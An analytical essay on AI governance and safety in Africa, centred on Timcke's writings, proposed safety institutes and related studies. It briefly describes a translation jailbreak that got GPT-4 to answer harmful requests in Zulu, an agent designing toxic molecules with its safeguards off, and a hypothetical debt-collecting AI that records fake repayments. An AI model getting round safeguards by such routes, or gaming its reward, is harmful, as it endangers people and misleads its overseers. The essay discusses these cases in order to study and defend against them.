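Even an information service can go wrong. In *The Hasty Deployment of AI in Government Demands Caution*, a March 2025 post, Timcke cites New York City's chatbot for small businesses, which told them how to get round local regulations. Reporters at The Markup had found that it told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, which is illegal. Timcke worries that such systems are opaque, biased and open to manipulation, and that citizens can't tell whose interests they serve. He fears a "chatbot democracy" that appears responsive while changing how people relate to the state in ways nobody has studied.

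He wants governments to assess the likely effects before they deploy anything. This is sensible, but some effects appear only when people use a service, so the assessment would have to include small trials. It should also compare the chatbot with the service people have now. A tool that is wrong one time in twenty may be unacceptable where a trained clerk answers the phone, but an improvement where the nearest clerk is a day's journey away.

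Someone outside government has to check on all this, and Timcke thinks journalists should. In the Daily Maverick piece, Timcke complains that too many of them cover AI as a story about technology rather than power. If a ministry announces an AI service that advises farmers on what to plant, a technology reporter might ask how accurate it is. Timcke would also have the reporter find out who sold it to the ministry, who keeps the farmers' data and whether the farmers get any of the profit.

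During South Africa's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, a civil society initiative called the Media20 wanted the group to require impact assessments for AI in government, fund newsrooms to build expertise, and support sanctions on governments that use disinformation laws against journalists. Timcke backs these demands. The funding is awkward because governments would help pay for scrutiny of themselves, and he doesn't say how newsrooms could take the money and stay independent.

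Timcke is right that reporters neglect ownership, but he contrasts ownership stories a little too sharply with technology stories. He also wants reporters to test companies' claims about what AI can do for development, which requires understanding its capabilities.

Timcke has been drawing these themes together in a manuscript he worked on at the EthicsLab, which the University of Cape Town lists as *AI and Democracy*. He was still completing it in July 2026, and there is no sign that it had been published by early December. His author's note in Africa Is a Country describes the subject as capitalist AI and "democratic and authoritarian governance". This suggests that he means to answer a question from his 2023 essay, whether democracies and autocracies adopt AI in clearly different ways. His writings on Africa so far include examples from both kinds of state but do not compare them systematically.

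### Eight pictures of Africa and AI

In their July 2026 essay for Africa Is a Country, Timcke and Nyamnjoh call the eight frames "competing scripts" for what Africa is and who should shape its future. One frame is named after ubuntu, the southern African idea that a person becomes a person through other people.

| Frame | What it shows | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| African renaissance 2.0 | Growth, inclusion and the state's capacity to plan | Debt, dependence and uneven ownership |
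| Vulnerability | Surveillance, bias and weak legal protection | Africans as people who shape technology themselves |
| Anti-colonial | Minerals, outsourced labour and foreign ownership | Differences within Africa, and Africans' own bargaining |
| Sovereignty | Control over infrastructure, purchasing and rules | Reliance on foreign suppliers, and states that don't serve their people |
| Ubuntu | Dignity, community and solidarity | Who holds the capital and sets the standards |
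| Linguistic justice | Speakers of languages that AI handles badly | Who owns a system that handles them well |
| Market pragmatist | Trade, common rules and investment | Labour, ownership and democratic control |
| Frugal innovator | Ingenuity with cheap devices and poor connections | The need for public investment |

Timcke had doubts about the anti-colonial frame before this essay. In the 2024 primer, he and his colleagues cautioned that the neocolonial view of AI often ignores what African governments and movements do for themselves. The criticism of sovereignty is newer and applies more directly to his own work. In August 2025 he presented "genuine technological sovereignty" as the alternative to extraction, but eleven months later he and Nyamnjoh warned against romanticising it. A state can declare authority over its data, as South Africa has in its cloud computing policy, while its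 ministries still rent foreign servers and hire foreign consultants. A state that gained real control might also use it badly. Uganda's facial recognition, which Timcke wrote about in 2024, is an obvious example.

Both corrections improve his position. The essay's treatment of truth is less satisfying. According to Africa Is a Country, what matters about the frames is how each directs attention, not whether any one of them "finally tells the truth". This is reasonable for Ubuntu, which is a moral outlook, but less so for the renaissance frame, because whether AI can speed up development is a factual question that researchers have begun to answer.

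### An AI tutor in Sierra Leone

In 2024 Gillwald wrote that the evidence for AI's developmental potential was modest, which was fair at the time. Some of the stronger evidence since then comes from a randomised trial that Google and the organisation Fab AI ran in late 2025 with 1,763 pupils at 12 schools in Sierra Leone's Port Loko District. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that the researchers randomly chose half of the 48 mathematics classes to use Google's AI tutor in half their lessons for eight weeks. Teachers planned the lessons, and pupils worked in pairs on a shared device. Teachers in the other classes had the same training but taught as usual.

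Pupils in classes with the tutor gained an extra 0.26 standard deviations in mathematics, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. In Google DeepMind's announcement, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, Ghahramani (2026) equates this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. The true effect could be much smaller or larger, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, but it registered the analysis in advance and had an outside firm write and administer the tests. The trial tested devices, pair work and AI together, so the software may not account for the whole gain.

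This is strong evidence against the view that AI's benefits for poor countries are only hype. It is weaker evidence against Gillwald's paradox, because the pupils who were already good at mathematics gained most. The benefit rose by about 0.2 for each standard deviation by which a pupil started above the average. On that estimate, a pupil one standard deviation above the average gained roughly 0.45, and one the same distance below gained only about 0.06. Similarly, in a World Bank trial of an AI tutor for English in Nigeria, which Martín De Simone and colleagues reported in 2025, pupils across the range of ability gained, and those who started ahead gained more.

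So the gap widened, while weaker pupils probably gained a little or stayed where they were. That is a reason to redesign the lessons rather than withhold the tutor. *Teaching with Gemini* lists motivation, reading and digital skills as the likely obstacles for pupils who start behind.

Bernstein's questions still apply when a tool works. Google owns the tutor, while Sierra Leonean teachers wrote the lessons that made it useful. The pupils got better at mathematics, and Google got evidence for its product and 113,344 messages to analyse, with personal details removed. Google.org and the Gates Foundation supported the trial. If Sierra Leone wanted the tutor in every school, somebody would have to pay for the tablets and the connection each year, and the ministry would want a contract that protected it if Google raised the price or withdrew the product.

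## The case for an African approach to AI safety

Timcke came to AI safety through a criticism of alignment, AI researchers' term for the technical problem of making a system reliably pursue the goals people intend. This is hard because engineers train modern AI systems on examples and rewards instead of writing out their behaviour, so a system may learn something other than what they wanted. In *The valley is getting wider and deeper* (Africa Is a Country, 2023), Timcke called the topic "rather vain" if it only meant matching a system to its design team's intentions. He thought it mattered more whether engineers align AI with human rights or with private property.

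Timcke worries about AI systems that harm people while doing what their owners intended. Suppose a lender trains an AI system to collect debts and rewards it for each repayment it records. If the system learns to record repayments that nobody made, the lender has a technical alignment problem. Engineers might fix this, and the system might then become very good at finding the most interest each borrower will put up with. It would be doing exactly what the lender intended while making the borrowers poorer.

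He is right that a technical solution would leave these borrowers no better off, but "vain" is too harsh. A government that wanted AI to protect human rights would also need systems that reliably do what they should, and the methods for building them are still imperfect. Timcke also observes that shareholders disapprove of people who want guardrails on very profitable activities. If so, companies racing each other will probably spend too little on technical alignment as well as on fairness.

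His remedies are mostly political. He wants governments to bring back the redistribution programmes they dropped in the last century. He expects little from codes of AI ethics, which have no means of enforcement and rarely deal with the transfer of wealth from poor to rich. He also predicted that insurers might restrict the use of AI once its errors led to expensive claims. By January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, was offering wording that excludes claims from generative AI.

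### An African AI safety institute

By late 2024 several governments, starting with Britain and the United States, had set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI systems and advise governments on their risks. No African country had one. Timcke proposed one for the whole continent that December in *Towards Tech Self-Determination*. Africa imports almost all its digital technology, and he argues that the technical standards built into these imports act as a "shadow regulation" that Africans can do little to change.

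The institute would study how AI models work, look for uses that address African problems, assess social effects and help governments to harmonise their policies. Timcke also wants it to examine supply chains, watch for misuse by armies and propagandists, and investigate racial bias and harm to artists. That is a lot of work for one organisation. Britain gave the forerunner of its institute £100 million to do a much narrower job. An African institute would probably have to manage on less, so its staff would need to know which tasks come first, but Timcke doesn't rank them.

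He wants three kinds of transparency about AI systems. Technological transparency would show how a company builds and deploys a system, objective transparency would show the system's goals, and decision-level transparency would give the reasons for particular decisions. For instance, a market trader who is refused a loan by a phone lender could learn what data the software used, whether the lender designed it to prevent defaults or to maximise fees, and why it turned her down.

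Disclosing goals looks the most useful of these, because a company could do it cheaply and without revealing its code. It may be impossible to get full reasons for each decision from a large neural network. Jonathan Shock, a mathematician who directs the University of Cape Town's AI initiative, made this point at a roundtable in February 2026. Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026) quotes him as saying that even someone who can examine a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, will find it "really difficult to tell what's actually happening in there". An institute might do better to run thousands of invented loan applications through the software and see which ones it rejects.

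Timcke admits that African institutions would struggle to investigate frontier models, the most advanced ones, before companies release them. He calls this an opportunity for approaches that draw on local knowledge. That is too optimistic, because testers can use local knowledge to check whether a health chatbot understands a mother in rural Kano, but not whether a model could help someone break into a power company's network.

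He also warns that the institute could become "a mere legitimation tool" for companies. This is a real danger because, as Liz Orembo (2026) points out in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, the existing institutes depend on voluntary arrangements with AI companies for access to their models. A company can let the arrangement lapse if it dislikes a report, or quote a favourable one in its advertisements. Timcke proposes to guard against this by having the institute study economic power as well as technology. That would help its staff notice pressure from companies but not resist it. A legal right to test models, freedom to publish the results and secure public funding would protect them better.

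The idea of a continental institute is also in some tension with the 2023 essay, in which Timcke warned that regulation by the African Union might seem beyond the influence of ordinary people. Such an institute could have the same problem, because a Kenyan voter who disliked its advice would have nobody to vote out. This matters less if the institute only tests and advises, and national parliaments still make the rules.

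### AI security and the Malabo Convention

In July 2025 Timcke turned from safety to security, which is mainly about deliberate attacks. In *AI security risk in Africa* (Timcke, 2025), he argues that weak and uneven digital infrastructure leaves African states open to AI-powered attacks on essential services, excessive surveillance and misinformation. He thinks poor security also holds back trade between countries and investment in digital businesses. He wants a coordinated continental response that protects people's rights, and he wants the African Union to revise the Malabo Convention to cover AI-specific threats.

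The Malabo Convention, formally the African Union Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, is a treaty adopted in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, in 2014. Countries that ratify it agree to outlaw computer crimes such as breaking into a network, protect personal data and regulate electronic commerce. It took effect only in June 2023, after a fifteenth country ratified it. Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa had not ratified it by then.

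A revision of the treaty could usefully require governments to test AI before it helps run a power grid, or to warn their neighbours about new kinds of attack. It would do less about the attacks themselves, because hacking into a bank is already a crime under the treaty, with or without AI. Timing is a bigger difficulty, because if a revision took nine years to come into force, as the original did, it would apply to technology that nobody can describe today. National computer emergency teams could start sharing warnings much sooner, without a new treaty.

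### Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety

The fullest statement of the African case is *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, August 2025). The paper treats AI safety as covering security, ethical, socioeconomic, environmental, technical and existential risks. Samuel Segun and Rachel Adams, of the Global Center on AI Governance, led the work. Timcke is one of 25 authors, so he may not have written any particular passage or fully agree with it.

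They borrow three classes of risk from the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired:

- Malicious use is deliberate harm. In Ghana, for example, criminals use deepfakes to pose as relatives in mobile money scams.
- Malfunction is harm from a system's own faults. A model that learned mostly from European and American data may misjudge African patients or borrowers, and a power cut can stop a diagnostic tool halfway through its work.
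- Systemic risk comes from the wider effects of AI on society. Kenya and Ghana have built up outsourcing industries that answer calls and process documents for foreign firms, which may soon use AI instead. Data centres may also compete with farmers for water.

Segun and colleagues call language models unreliable at mathematics and doubt that the current design can overcome such problems. AI systems have since become very strong at mathematics, and the tutor that raised pupils' scores in Sierra Leone was built on a language model. Their argument about outsourcing, however, has become more pressing as AI systems have become more capable.

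They report that only 26.8 per cent of the African states measured showed "any concrete activity" on safety, accuracy or reliability. The figure comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI, whose researchers looked for evidence of government frameworks, government actions and work by non-state actors. They found at least one of these in 11 of the 41 African countries they assessed.

"Concrete" is rather generous, since a country could qualify through the work of a university or charity even if its government had done nothing. Kenya was the only country with evidence of all three, and part of that evidence is a digital master plan saying that a future AI plan should ensure safety. But the researchers stopped collecting data in November 2023, so they missed the African Union's strategy and South Africa's policy framework, both from 2024. The number fairly reflects a low starting point, but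 it was nearly two years old when the paper came out.

Segun and colleagues make five recommendations. They want governments to base AI policy on human rights and give priority to the people most exposed to economic harm. They want an African AI safety institute that would test locally developed models and seek enough computing power to evaluate foreign ones. They propose teaching the public about AI, starting in school, and building an early warning system for deepfakes and organised disinformation, tested for accuracy in at least 25 African languages. They also want the African Union to hold an annual forum for at least ten years to track new risks and bargain collectively with technology companies.

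The early warning system is the riskiest of these. It would monitor social media, messaging and radio for inflammatory stories in languages such as Swahili and Oromo. This could save lives if it gave peacemakers a day's notice of an attack. But the same software could find a government's critics, and Segun and colleagues say that many African leaders have a poor record of tolerating opposition. They expect journalists and community groups to benefit from the warnings. The system would be safer if such groups ran it and it did not monitor private messages.

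At a webinar on 9 September 2025, Timcke said that "AI safety without justice is just safety for some". According to Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety*, he called for a cross-border institute, a transparency framework, AI built with varied African languages and cultures in mind, attention to economic justice, and coordination across the continent.

Timcke's list and the paper's both include the institute, coordination and languages. His demand for transparency comes from his 2024 proposal. Segun and colleagues describe the threat to African jobs at some length, but none of their recommendations offers help to people who lose their jobs. Timcke's fourth point makes labour markets part of governing AI, though he doesn't say whether he would tax automation, retrain workers or do something else.

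### How much should safety cover?

The argument for a broad definition is that a system can pass every test and still harm people. Orembo, who leads international and regional engagement at RIA, distinguishes model risks, which come from what an AI system can do, from deployment risks, which arise when institutions use it. A model might refuse to help with a biological weapon and still endanger a patient. A scientific panel reporting to the United Nations described machine translations that rendered the word for antibiotics as "insecticides". Orembo argues that safety testers seldom catch such errors because they seldom test the languages involved.

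Others think safety specialists should concentrate on severe risks from highly capable models, because an engineered pandemic can't be undone the way a bad credit-scoring rule can be repealed. Labour ministries and environmental agencies already exist, even if they are short of money, but few African officials are responsible for checking whether a new model could help someone make a weapon. Africa also has few AI safety specialists, so work on one problem leaves them less time for others.

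Electronic waste illustrates a drawback of defining AI risk broadly. Segun and colleagues count it as an AI risk, and note that the world produced 62 million tonnes in 2022. Peng Wang and colleagues estimated in *Nature Computational Science* in 2024 that generative AI would add a total of 1.2 to 5 million tonnes over the decade to 2030. That is less than 1 per cent of all electronic waste over the decade, even if annual waste stayed at its 2022 level. The workers who burn old cables in Accra need protection, but an environmental regulator should provide it, and AI safety researchers have little to add.

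Concern about severe AI risks also comes from within Africa. In May 2025, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo warned African leaders in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* that advanced AI could cause large-scale devastation, or even human extinction, before it delivered the benefits they hoped for. At the September webinar, Darlington Akogo, of the African company minoHealth AI, described an experiment with Moremi Bio, an AI agent for biological research. With its safeguards off, the agent designed about 1,000 toxic proteins and 5,000 toxic small molecules. The experiment shows that an African laboratory can investigate this kind of danger. Akogo's team judged the toxicity by computer and made none of the substances, so the results don't show that an amateur could produce a working poison.

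Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, takes a different view. At the February 2026 roundtable, he argued that some scientists should study rogue AI, but that the real existential threats to Africa are to democracy, social harmony and human agency. These threats are serious and already here, but calling them existential doesn't help anyone set priorities, because the loss of democracy, unlike extinction, can be reversed, as it has been in several African countries.

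Jantina de Vries, a bioethicist who directs the EthicsLab, objects from the opposite direction. The University of Cape Town's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025) describes an EthicsLab webinar in June 2025 at which de Vries asked whether ethics loses its critical edge when people absorb it into safety. They may treat political problems as technical ones, or assume that preventing harm is the same as achieving justice. This objection should trouble Timcke, who made much the same complaint about datafication in his second book. If job losses become a "risk" for an institute to measure, for example, people may stop arguing about who should own the machines.

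Timcke's own position seems to have moved a little. In the 2024 primer, he and his colleagues urged researchers to study the relationships around AI rather than its inherent properties, whereas the definition in the 2025 paper includes existential risk. But Segun and colleagues hardly develop that part of their definition, and they don't discuss human extinction or engineered diseases. One heading mentions loss of control, which in the *International AI Safety Report* means AI systems operating outside anyone's control, but the text below it is about drones, mercenaries and terrorists who might seize weapons. Better evidence of a change is that Timcke, after hearing Akogo, agreed that this was an area "we cannot afford to neglect".

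The primer's advice works badly for such dangers. If a model could guide an amateur through making a toxin, the harm to victims would be much the same whoever owned the model. Ownership matters earlier, when a company decides whether to delay a release for more tests. Segun and colleagues say that large companies have cut back on safety measures as they compete for customers. A political economist is well placed to explain why and to suggest what might change this, which would contribute more to the study of severe risks than a wider definition does.

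Both sides should want AI models to be tested for safety in African languages. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach of Brown University translated 520 harmful requests into other languages and gave them to OpenAI's GPT-4. The model gave harmful answers to about 1 per cent of the requests in English and 53 per cent in Zulu. Anyone with free translation software could have done the same, so the weakness in Zulu endangered English speakers too. Newer models may well do better, but somebody has to check each one, and people who speak the languages can do it best. Such testing seems a better first job for an African institute than most of those on Timcke's list.

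### An institute or a task force?

Wiaterek and colleagues would start smaller than an institute, with a temporary working group of African experts to agree on a regional position and represent the continent abroad. The Africa AI Council, initiated in 2025 by Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries, would convene the group. The Council would then create a permanent task force to check AI models against safety standards and help countries build their own units. As those units matured, the task force would become a forum where they share what they learn.

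The main advantage of a task force inside the Council is speed, since the experts already exist and a working group could meet within weeks. The main drawback is the Council itself, which Joanna Wiaterek and colleagues expect to emphasise innovation and avoid heavy regulation. A task force there might find it awkward to announce that a popular product was unsafe. An independent institute would have more freedom but would take longer to set up. The task force could grow into an institute, and supporters don't treat the two as rivals. Wiaterek and Cecil Abungu also co-wrote the August 2025 paper that calls for an institute.

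Orembo made the case for an institute again in July 2026. She argues that Africa needs to do more than join discussions led by others, because countries that can't test imported systems must rely on evidence from elsewhere. Few of the continent's 54 countries could afford their own testing body, so she wants a regional one that operates through the African Union and includes the civil society groups that often see harm first. Pooling scarce experts makes sense, but relying on the Union is more doubtful, given how slowly its 2019 working group on AI moved.

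By late 2026 there was still no sign of a continental institute, and it is unclear whether the Council ever convened the working group. The nearest thing is the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which the University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance launched on 28 September 2025 (Julius, 2025, *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*). It is a university research centre and has no official power over companies. Its funders are Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign ministry (AI4D, 2025, *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security*). A centre for African priorities therefore depends on decisions in Ottawa and London, though foreign money doesn't make its research worse.

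National governments have made uneven progress. Kenya belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, though it had no institute of its own in mid-2025. Its Communications Authority has since set up a scheme for supervising new AI applications, but Orembo says the country still needs the technical capacity to test imported frontier models. Rwanda approved a national AI agency in June 2026 (Whitehead, 2026, *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency*), but it is a general body, not a safety institute.

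South Africa came closer to creating an AI safety institute when its cabinet approved a draft policy in March 2026 that included one. Journalists at News24 then found that some of the draft's academic sources did not exist. acts.co.za's *Withdrawal of Draft National AI Policy* (2026) counts at least six fabricated citations among 67, apparently generated by an AI tool whose output nobody had checked. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, called it "a major embarrassment", according to Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026), and formally withdrew the whole draft in June. If anything, the mistake suggests that the government would benefit from a safety institute.

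The newest centre is in Eswatini, where the national standards authority and AICE Africa, an organisation that provides AI expertise and training, launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence on 27 October 2026. allAfrica (2026) reports that they plan a laboratory to test AI systems against international standards while allowing for African languages and conditions. The laboratory is still a proposal, and the centre will begin by reorganising the authority's work around a new AI platform. AICE Africa is responsible for technical implementation and for teaching the authority's staff how to govern AI. If it also builds the platform, the authority should have someone else test it.
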